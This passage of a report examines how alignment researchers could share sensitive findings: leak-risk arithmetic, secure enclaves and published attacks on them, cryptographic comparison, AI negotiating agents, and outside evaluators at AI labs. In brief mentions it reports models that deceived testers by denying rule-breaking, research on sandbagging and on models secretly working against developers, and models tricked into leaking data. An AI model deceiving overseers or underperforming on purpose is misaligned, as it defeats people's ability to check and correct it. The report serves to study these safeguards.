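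Intellipedia, a set of wikis that the agencies announced in 2006, was one response. Anyone cleared for a classified network could read that network's wiki and edit it under their own name. When insurgents in Iraq started putting chlorine in homemade bombs, analysts wrote a page about them in a couple of days without having to arrange a meeting, according to Thomas Fingar, then the head of analysis for US intelligence. By early 2014, the top-secret wiki had more than 110,000 pages and about 250,000 user accounts.

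Those numbers measure how much people used the wiki, not whether it improved their conclusions. Supporters within the agencies complained that analysts still had to write their official reports in separate systems, so Intellipedia added to their work rather than replacing any of it. Researchers in a restricted circle might similarly neglect a shared forum if their employers reward them only for internal reports.

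The same push for sharing led the State Department to make many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified military network. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that November. Manning's job concerned Iraq, but she could read cables from embassies worldwide, and nothing stopped her from downloading them in bulk. The State Department then cut the network's access to its cable database, which made the cables harder to reach for everyone who had used them properly.

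At least half a million people could reportedly use the network. Suppose each had only a one in 100,000 chance of ever leaking. By the calculation Conjecture used for its own staff, 30 such people would have a 99.97% chance of keeping a secret, while 500,000 would have less than a 1% chance. Screening people more carefully can't do much for a group that large. Limiting how much each person could read or copy would have helped more, and that is partly a technical problem.

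### How the circles compare

| Circle | Who admitted readers | Wait for access | Whether members caught errors | Whether secrets escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | The army, which accepted Britain's vetting of its own scientists | Access came with the job | Yes, and they also caught a danger at Oak Ridge | Yes, to the Soviet Union |
| Cold War laboratories | The government, after a background investigation | Access came with clearance | Sometimes, as with Excalibur | Yes, though most of the literature stayed secret |
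| Bird flu papers | Nobody, because the system never opened | No access before publication | A wider meeting cleared up a misunderstanding | A dissenter's letter leaked, and the journals then published the papers |
| Botulinum "type H" | The discoverers | At least two years for the CDC | Only after outsiders got the strain | No known leak |
| AI-designed toxins | An independent nonprofit | No public figures | Too early to tell | No known leak |
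| Diplomatic cables | Any agency that gave staff access to the network | None beyond clearance | Unclear | Yes, about 250,000 cables |

Los Alamos is the best evidence that a closed group can keep most of the benefit of openness, but it had advantages that alignment researchers lack. Its scientists lived together, worked for one employer toward one goal, and faced prison or execution for spying. Researchers at rival AI companies have employers who gain when the others fall behind, and those who leak usually risk a lawsuit or their job. A circle of academics and nonprofit researchers would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might not include the people with access to the most capable models.

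A circle for sharing alignment findings could be small and still useful, which is one advantage alignment has over the intelligence agencies. Suppose each reader of a finding has a 10% chance of noticing a serious error in it and a 0.5% chance of leaking the finding.

| Readers | Chance that somebody notices the error | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 5% |
| 30 | 96% | 14% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% |

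Going from 10 readers to 30 raises the chance of catching the error by 31 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 9. Going from 30 to 100 raises the chance of catching the error by only 4 points and the chance of a leak by 25. These figures are invented, and real readers who share a background will tend to miss the same errors, but a few dozen well-chosen people could plausibly do most of the checking.

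A small circle is much less suited to follow-on research, because the gatekeeper has to know in advance who could use a finding. Rummel and Johnson were obvious candidates to study a botulinum toxin. Far more biologists used public gene sequences after 2001, and no committee could have listed them beforehand. If an alignment finding turned out to be most useful to someone in another field, a committee would have had no reason to invite that person, and they would not have known to apply.

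## What can secure collaboration tools hide, and at what price?

A restricted circle can include more people at the same total risk if each of them is less likely to leak. By Conjecture's formula, if each of *n* readers keeps a secret with probability *q*, the probability that they all keep it is *q*ⁿ. For 30 readers and a *q* of 99%, that is 74%. If a tool cut each reader's risk of leaking from 1% to 0.2%, the circle could grow to about 150 readers with the same 26% chance of a leak, because 0.998^150 is also about 0.74.

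Whether the circle should grow that much depends on what the extra readers contribute. A new reader causes a leak that wouldn't otherwise happen only if the first *n* readers all keep the secret and the new one doesn't, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*ⁿ. If a leak would shorten the safety margin by *L* months, the reader is worth admitting when they are expected to add more than (1 − *q*)*q*ⁿ*L* months. With 30 readers already admitted, a 1% risk each and a leak that would shorten the margin by 12 months, the 31st has to add about 0.09 months, or just under three days. If the risk is 0.2% each, they have to add less than a day.

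Suppose again that each reader has a 10% chance of noticing a serious error, and that catching it is worth six months. The first reader adds 0.6 months on average, but the thirtieth adds only 0.03. By the rule above, the circle should have 17 readers if each has a 1% risk of leaking and 32 if each has a 0.2% risk. The tool would allow five times as many readers at the same total risk, but error-checking alone justifies only about twice as many. Follow-on research could justify more, since each new reader may think of a use for the finding that nobody else would.

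These figures depend on how long the secret has to last. Conjecture notes that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the secret each year, 30 readers have only a 5% chance of keeping it for a decade.

Real leaks are also correlated. Ten colleagues who leave together for the same competitor may all talk or all stay quiet, which makes at least one leak less likely than the formula predicts. A shared computer system adds a risk that the formula leaves out. If there is a 2% chance that somebody breaks into the server, that chance is the same for three readers as for 300, and choosing trustworthy readers doesn't reduce it.

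### Repositories with access lists and logs

The simplest tool is a folder on a server that only listed people can open, with a log of who opened what. At Conjecture, anyone on a secret project can propose a new member. All current members hear about the proposal first and can object, and the coordinator can veto it. People who leave the project go on a separate list, because they still know the secret.

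An access list hides files from everyone except the people on it and the administrators who run the server. It takes hardly any extra computing power, so the main drawback is the time people spend applying for access and waiting for an answer.

A log narrows down who could have leaked something, but it doesn't stop anyone from leaking. The server can also limit how much each person reads. If Chelsea Manning had been able to open only 50 diplomatic cables a day, copying 250,000 would have taken nearly 14 years. A limit like that wouldn't stop someone from taking a two-page description of a training method, and anyone who can read a page can photograph the screen.

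### Experiments without a copy

With structured access, outside researchers send prompts or code to a model on the company's servers and get back the results. The company keeps the weights and can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves the server. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so copying it out at one gigabyte a day would take about 1,000 days. A competitor may not need the weights, though, if it can train its own model on the model's answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing.

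The main drawback of hiding parts of a model is that outsiders can't do some kinds of research. Researchers who receive only the model's text can test whether it flatters its users, but to study how it represents a lie, they need its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it produces an answer. Activations reveal more about the model's design than text does, so a company that lets outsiders see more gets better research but gives away more of its secrets.

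Structured access also protects only the company that owns the model. The company can read every prompt, so an outside group can't use structured access to hide a hazardous idea or a secret test from it. If the company learns the questions in a deception test, it can train the model to pass without making it more honest.

Straumli AI, a company that designs tools to help AI developers and auditors coordinate, has a partial remedy called hashmarking, which hides a test's answers but not its questions. The test writers publish a hash of each correct answer, a string of characters that is easy to compute from the answer but practically impossible to turn back into it. The developer hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two strings match. This is useful when publishing the answers could help an attacker, such as with questions about biological weapons. But if a question has only 50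 plausible answers, anyone can hash all 50 and see which one matches.

### Secure enclaves

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can protect both sides. It is a section of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory and isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Suppose a company wants to hide its model, and an outside group wants to hide a new test for deception. They could proceed as follows:

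1. The two sides agree on a program that runs the test on the model and releases only the score.
2. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key stored in the hardware.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and the fingerprint against the agreed program. The random number proves that the reply is not an old one.
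5. The company sends its model and the group sends its test, both encrypted, and the enclave runs the program.

Engineers call steps 2 to 4 attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that an enclave separates control of the data from control of the chip. The two sides don't need to trust each other or whoever runs the machine, but they have to trust the manufacturer. They also have to check the agreed program carefully, because the enclave will run even a program that releases too much.

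Enclaves slow AI models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors. The enclave generally reduced text output per second by less than 10% and increased the delay for each piece of text by less than 20%. Splitting the work between two processors raised the overhead to 12–24%. On Nvidia's H100 chips, output fell by 4–8%.

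Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a performance loss on newer chips of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Calculations on the chip ran as fast as before, and the extra time went on encrypting data sent between chips. In one artificial test, a program took 2.41 times as long in the enclave as outside it when it sent its instructions one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when it bundled them together. The loss was 10–13% when training a model on eight chips, because the chips had to exchange more data.

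Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the security was sound. They also found that Nvidia's tools for analysing slow code are partly disabled in an enclave, to avoid leaking protected data. A small alignment group might therefore spend more on an expert to set up the software than on the extra computing time.

### How researchers have broken enclaves

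In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on enclaves from both Intel and AMD. They placed a small device between a server's memory and the slot it plugs into, to record everything passing through (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

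The device records only encrypted data, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can therefore watch the machine encrypt known values, build a dictionary of the results, and use it to identify later values. Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract a key that Intel's chips rely on for attestation. Anyone with that key can run an unprotected program and sign a statement that it is inside an enclave. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could also use stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

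Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, uses a similar device to make several memory addresses point to the same physical location. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both attacks to the same type of encryption and considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic. Intel repeats its position in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its enclaves' protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

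This is a serious problem for the deception test, because the outside group wants to hide its test from the company, and the company can open the machine if the enclave is in its own data centre. It would be safer to use the data centre of a third party with no interest in either secret.

The two sides would then need to know that the machine is in that data centre. Sakurai, who works for a company that has built a tool for this, proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for each chip's unique number. Checking the certificate adds about five milliseconds to attestation. The check exposes an attacker who passes off their own machine as the data centre's, but it can't help if the attackers are the data centre's staff.

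Other attacks don't require anyone to open the machine. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, in which an attacker who controls the host computer observes which parts of memory an Intel enclave reads. To process a prompt, a language model first looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The pattern of lookups reveals the prompt even though the memory stays encrypted, and TDXRay's reconstructions were over 90% similar to the original text. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors, which derive their attestation keys from it.

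Enclaves are therefore good protection against a curious administrator, but much weaker protection against a skilled and determined owner of the machine.

### Computing on data that nobody else can read

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three AI labs have seen a safety method fail 4, 9 and 2 times, and want to know the total without revealing their own numbers. Each lab splits its number into three random pieces whose sum has the same last two digits as the number. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other labs.

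| | Piece held by lab 1 | Piece held by lab 2 | Piece held by lab 3 | Total | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1's number | 61 | 80 | 63 | 204 | 04 |
| Lab 2's number | 35 | 22 | 52 | 109 | 09 |
| Lab 3's number | 90 | 47 | 65 | 202 | 02 |
| What each lab announces | 86 | 49 | 80 | 215 | 15 |

Each lab adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The announcements add up to 215, and the last two digits of that give the total number of failures, 15. Lab 1 has seen only one random piece of each of the other labs' numbers.

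However, labs 1 and 3 could pool their numbers, subtract them from the total of 15 and learn that lab 2 had 9 failures. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the total itself reveals the number. The method also can't stop a lab from entering a false number, so a lab embarrassed by its failures could report none.

With homomorphic encryption, one party encrypts its data, another performs calculations on the encrypted version, and only the first can decrypt the result. An alignment group could in principle use it to send secret test questions to a company's model without the company being able to read the questions or the answers.

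Both techniques are very slow for AI models. Computing something like *Q*ⁿ takes only multiplication, but a neural network also includes steps that are hard to carry out on encrypted or divided data. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that small networks took 50 to 200 times as long under multi-party computation, not counting communication between the parties. According to Chrapek and colleagues, homomorphic encryption can make operations up to 10,000 times slower.

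Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use these techniques to run Transformers. The largest model run on any of them had 13 billion parameters, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token (a word or part of a word). This estimate is rough because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had published results that could be compared directly.

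*From Models to Services* (2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours, and a safety test with 1,000 such answers would take nearly two years. A well-configured enclave with a 3% overhead would add 18 minutes to a ten-hour test.

The techniques are still improving. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a single H100 chip to run all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token input in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. But most systems in the review assume that all parties follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Protecting against parties who cheat adds considerably more overhead.

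Multi-party computation is much more practical for simple questions. Straumli AI proposes a protocol that would tell AI companies whether any competitor is more than, say, 10% ahead on some measure, without revealing anybody's actual progress. A company that learned it was not far behind might feel less pressure to rush. The protocol would work only if the companies reported their progress honestly.

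### Do two project lists overlap?

Two alignment groups could also use cryptography to find out whether they are duplicating work. The relevant technique is private set intersection, which finds the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose the groups have these lists:

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| Debate with a weaker judge | Debate with a weaker judge |
| Detecting sandbagging | Finding models that hide their abilities |
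| Training models to admit mistakes | Removing knowledge of weapons |
| | Auditing reward models |

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, so the second project is the same on both lists.

One way to compare the lists is to disguise each title twice, once with each group's secret number:

1. Both groups use the same public formula to turn each title into a number. Suppose the debate project becomes 3.
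2. Group A raises 3 to a secret power, 5, divides the result by an agreed prime number, 23, and keeps the remainder. Since 3^5 is 243, the remainder is 13. Group B does the same with its own secret power, 7, and gets 2.
3. The groups exchange these numbers, and each applies its own secret power to what it receives. Group A turns 2 into 9, because 2^5 is 32. Group B turns 13 into 9 as well.
4. They compare the doubly disguised lists. Both contain a 9, so the groups have a project in common.

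The order of the two powers doesn't matter, so identical titles always become identical numbers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out another group's secret power. If the groups keep their lists in order, each can also see which of its own projects matched.

If the groups used only the public formula, group B could apply it to thousands of plausible project titles and see which ones appeared on group A's list. With secret powers, group B can test its guesses only by including them in the comparison. It might still pad its own list with guesses, so the groups should agree on a maximum length.

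Both groups learn that they share the debate project. They also learn that one list has three items and the other four, unless they add dummy entries. An organisation like Conjecture, which wants to hide how many secret projects it has, would need to add them.

The comparison misses the sandbagging project because the groups described it in different words. Changing a single letter in a title produces an unrelated number, so exact matching fails when two titles mean the same thing but are worded differently. Group A may then wrongly conclude that nobody else is working on sandbagging, which is worse than not knowing. Approximate matching can handle spelling mistakes and inconsistent formatting, but not two different descriptions of one idea.

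The groups could instead choose their projects from a shared catalogue of topics. If the topics are broad, the comparison will report overlaps between projects that have little in common, but if they are narrow, two groups may put the same project under different headings. A truly new idea would not be in the catalogue, and asking for an entry to be added would reveal the idea.

A language model can compare lists by meaning. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) put one inside an enclave. In one of their examples, three parties each submit two drug names. No drug appears on more than one list, but the model can report that all three parties prescribe anticoagulants and anti-inflammatory painkillers.

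An enclave doesn't stop someone from tricking the model into repeating what the others submitted, so Duddu and He trained the model to resist such requests and added a second program that checks its answers and rewords any that give away sensitive details. Very little leaked in their tests, though they did not consider attacks like TDXRay. Rewording works better for drug lists than for research, because a hospital can safely reveal that it prescribes anticoagulants, but the general description of an alignment project may be the part its owners want to hide.

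Even a perfect comparison would recover only some of the benefit of sharing plans. A group that discovers an overlap learns which project it might drop, but not which approaches nobody is trying. A joint computation could assign each group an untested approach, provided the groups could first agree on a list of approaches.

### AI agents that read both sides' secrets

Suppose one group has a method that another might want to buy. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that the buyer can't judge the method without knowing what it is, but once they know, they no longer have to pay for it. A seller who foresees this problem, known as Arrow's disclosure paradox, says nothing, so a trade that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the seller can discover a breach and prove it in court.

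Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, suggest having two AI agents negotiate inside an enclave:

1. The seller gives its agent the idea, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The seller's agent explains the idea to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents negotiate a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, it deletes the idea and the whole conversation.

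In their model, suppose an idea is worth $100,000 if the two sides make a deal and $40,000 to the seller alone. Without protection, the seller keeps quiet and gets $40,000, and the buyer gets nothing. In the enclave, the agents split the extra $60,000 equally, so the buyer pays $70,000 for the idea. The budget limits the loss if the buyer's agent mistakenly offers too much.

The seller could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the idea works without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, the buyer might not think to ask for the right proof. For example, someone who wants a forklift might accept proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but an elephant could also fit that description. Second, the proof could be an idea hazard, because competitors would learn from it that the thing can be done.

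The plan depends on enclaves that researchers have since shown how to break. Stephenson and colleagues recognised this risk and suggested splitting a valuable secret among enclaves run by several providers, so that no single provider could reconstruct it. They also warned that the agents might make more mistakes when inventions are more complicated. That would be a problem in alignment, where even experts disagree about which ideas are useful.

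AI agents may also misjudge when it is safe to share information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to describe an invention to a potential investor, and had another model score how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. Without an enclave, the average was 0.30. Just telling the models that they were in an enclave raised it to 0.45. Adding a successful attestation raised it only slightly, to 0.47, but a failed one cut it to 0.09.

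Models varied widely around the average after a successful attestation. Seven revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o became much more secretive. The attestations were fake and no model was in an enclave, so the experiment tests how models respond to evidence, not whether the system works. The results suggest that people should check the attestation themselves before handing over a secret, rather than leave the decision to the agent.

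Alignment groups might find it more useful to ask about each other's private results than to buy or sell them. One group could ask whether anything in another's results suggests that its own method will fail, and the agents would answer only yes or no. One answer reveals little, but the answers to 20 carefully chosen questions can pick out a single possibility from about a million. The groups would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

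### Protecting data and protecting ideas

Deletion protects the seller only if there is no deal. If there is a deal, a person learns the idea and can pass it on, since human memory cannot be selectively erased, as Bottazzi and Park point out.

Tools that protect data work by withholding it or withdrawing access to it. An outside researcher can test a company's model for a year without getting the weights, and can no longer use the model once the company closes the account. But closing the account can't take back what the researcher has learned, such as why a certain training method works. Although a contract can forbid them to discuss the method or use it elsewhere, they can't choose to forget it, and it may influence which experiments they try next without their noticing.

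Limits on data transfer also do little to protect ideas, because ideas take little data to convey. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take years to steal. But the key to a new training method might fit in a paragraph, which is shorter than many of the answers a researcher would legitimately receive.

How much lost speed the tools can recover therefore depends on whether anyone has to understand the secret. Two groups can discover that they are duplicating a project without explaining it to each other. An outsider can check whether a safety test gives the same result on a new model without seeing the test's questions. But a reviewer has to understand a theory to look for flaws in it, and a researcher can't deliberately build on an idea that nobody has explained to them. So the tools are much more useful to a company that wants to protect its model weights than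 to a group like MIRI that wants to keep its insights secret.

AI agents are a partial exception, because their owners can delete them. Two groups could put their secret findings in an enclave, have agents look for useful ways to combine them, and then erase the agents and their notes. The groups would still have to decide what the agents could report. If the agents found a better alignment method, someone would have to learn how it worked to check it.

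## Have alignment researchers used such tools, and what stood in the way?

In 2022, a researcher writing as porby tried to find out whether people in alignment wanted a secure way to share hazardous work. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby proposed an online platform where anyone could submit findings but only approved people could read them. As far as porby could tell, no such platform existed. Researchers shared private documents with people they knew, which is hard to extend safely to strangers.

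### A platform that nobody wanted to run

To show who would use the platform, porby imagined three people:

- An independent researcher finds a trick that makes models learn and generalise much faster. It does well on tests of whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless, but it would be just as useful for capabilities. The researcher thinks somebody in alignment should know about it, but has no trusted contacts and fears telling the wrong person.
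- Another independent researcher wants to start an alignment project that draws on obscure published work about capabilities. Asking in public whether anyone has already tried it would draw attention to that work.
- An employee of a large company comes across an internal result that matters for alignment. The company won't pursue it because it doesn't improve capabilities, and won't release it because it might reveal future products. The employee gives up.

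A private platform could plausibly help both independent researchers. It is less clear how it would help the employee, because the company owns the result and would treat an unauthorised submission as a leak.

People could submit anything from a question to a full paper with its code, and could set a minimum access level for each item. Only a handful of people could read the most sensitive material. Most users could not search for related work themselves, so this small group would have to monitor submissions and tell people about overlaps, much as Conjecture's coordinator does within one company. Ranking users on a single scale of access would not work either, because a company might show a secret to a junior researcher at a nonprofit but hide it from a senior one at a rival.

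After publishing the proposal, porby asked roughly a dozen people in the field about it. They generally thought the platform might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Nobody was keen to do the coordinating, so the platform would have had to pay trusted, well-informed people to do it instead of research. In addition, porby expected large organisations to post only what they would have published anyway. Afterwards, porby still thought the field had a serious gap in coordination, but no longer thought this design would fill it.

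The poll was too small and informal to settle much. Even if one researcher in ten were keen to coordinate, a random sample of twelve would include none of them about 28% of the time (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). The twelve people polled were also not a random sample, and they were judging a description of a platform that had no users yet.

Leventov, who worried that private research was making outside safety work ineffective, objected that porby had asked the wrong question. He thought the problem was one for the whole field, so it didn't matter much whether the platform solved any one person's difficulties. Suppose each member shares findings that save every other member two days a year, and taking part takes up 20 days of each member's time. Someone who joins nine others saves only 18 days, but someone who joins 29 others saves 58. Before anyone has joined, each person might sensibly decline, even though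 they would all be better off if enough of them joined.

Leventov proposed a simpler design, a single workspace like the internal wiki, chat and shared drive of an AI safety organisation. Every member could read everything, so nobody would have to manage permissions or connect people who couldn't see each other's work, but more people could leak each secret. He intended the space only for mildly hazardous discussions, where a leak would do limited harm.

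He could not imagine such a workspace going unused, because at least three people had written posts about the problem and readers had agreed with them. This sample is no better than porby's dozen, since people who have a problem are the most likely to write about it. But the discussion contains one first-hand report of lost research. When a newcomer asked what to do about potentially dangerous ideas, porby replied that one option was not to work on them, and reported dropping a few lines of research for that reason.

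A lack of software was not the main obstacle. One commenter suggested building the platform on GlobaLeaks, a free program for receiving whistleblowers' tips, and porby had considered using private GitHub repositories.

### Remote experiments, enclaves and warnings

Some tools that would support this kind of sharing exist. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with US government funding, runs large open models on shared computers. A researcher can send it code that reads a model's internal activations, or changes them partway through an answer to see the effect. The weights of these models are already public, so the service mainly saves researchers the expense of running them. A company could offer the same kind of access to a closed model, at some risk to its secrets.

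At least one trial has used secure enclaves for AI evaluation. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test a model without either side seeing the other's material. They used an old public model and public questions in place of real secrets, so the trial is evidence that the method can work, but not that a company would trust it with its best model.

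In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a broader agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The agreement covers warnings better than research. A company could use it to report a new way of breaking through a model's safeguards, but a half-finished theory of why models deceive people doesn't fit any of the three categories.

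### Rivals testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. According to a brief account by Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests. Findings like these can help alignment researchers see where safety training fails without explaining how to build a stronger model. The results don't show how much time the exchange saved, since each company might have found the same faults by itself.

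The two companies later discussed a legally binding agreement to continue. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that each would have tested the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface and kept none of the data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item, reports that the proposal excluded unreleased models and that the talks took place earlier in 2026.

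Rai and Mint both described the negotiations as still under way in September, but they relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline refers to the talks in the past tense. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a summary of the same reporting, according to which the companies drafted contracts and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

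Ehsan suggests that testing would have shown a rival each model's weaknesses and given it answers it could use to train a cheaper copy. Both risks are real, but they probably don't explain much here, because a rival can already buy access to a commercial model. The agreement would have protected the data better than an ordinary sale does, since both sides would have promised to keep none of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

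Outside evaluators have gained much more access than rival companies. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The review was deliberately narrow and produced 17 recommendations. For a later review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

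By October 2026, six METR employees were working with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Customer data and legally privileged documents remain off limits, along with the design of the models, according to Reuters. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrower access and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

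Outside reviewers who are given access to a company's confidential research may be able to publish their conclusions but not the evidence behind them. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

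That reason is plausible, since evidence on how one company speeds up its research could well help another do the same. In terms of the safety margin, publishing it might have a large *c*. But much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have helped with this, but they can't see the evidence. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where its reasoning depends on hidden material.

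OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

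The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, comes closest to joint research. Its staff will analyse models during training to help find faults and improve alignment. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings. Most of the other work resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmatory assessment, in which outsiders check how a developer tested its model and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. Such checks can catch errors, but they don't give the wider field new methods to build on.

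### A standards body on the way

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with other leading AI companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no reliable report that they had.

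The Authority would set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its founders had not agreed whether it should test models itself, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Meta and many developers of open models would initially fall outside its scope. Shared incident reports could help alignment researchers avoid methods that have already failed elsewhere, if the reports reach people outside the member companies.

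Two weeks after OpenAI's statement, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to bring in outside auditors and meet regularly about safety standards, but the accord is not legally binding, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had promised to hire the auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

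| Arrangement | What outsiders may see | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other | Each other's models | Finished in 2025, with published results |
| Binding testing agreement between them | Commercial models only | Reportedly abandoned before signing |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Working, with a report published in November |
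| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Unreleased models, code and data, depending on the task | Agreements signed, reports to come |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not specified | Promised by the end of December |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Planned |

### Vetting and coordinators' time

Any restricted circle needs someone to decide whom to admit. As a shortcut, porby considered accepting people who had already passed a grant-maker's checks, but the circle would then repeat the grant-maker's mistakes. If those checks miss one untrustworthy applicant in ten, a second, independent check of the same quality would cut this to one in a hundred.

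Better tools can make quick vetting safer when the secret is a file, but they help much less when it is an idea. They also can't settle who counts as independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, which would exclude former employees who kept their shares, even though they may understand its systems better than any other outsider.

Since porby's poll, technology has probably improved most in its ability to save coordinators' time. At five minutes a pair, a person would need about 100 hours to check 50 submissions for overlaps (1,225 pairs) and almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to check 200 (19,900 pairs). A language model could now make the first comparison, inside an enclave if necessary. If it flagged 2% of the 19,900 pairs for a person to check, about 33 hours of work would remain. The coordinator would still have to decide whether each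 overlap was real and whether it was safe to introduce the two researchers.

Evaluators now do some of what porby wanted from coordinators. METR sees confidential work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice if the two companies were repeating each other's alignment research. But its job is to assess risk, and its confidentiality terms presumably prevent it from telling one company what the other is doing. It also has few people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because just keeping up with its documents would take most of their time. Krell's firm sells security services and he gives no measurements, but six people clearly can't read everything that a large company's researchers write.

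### Why share at all?

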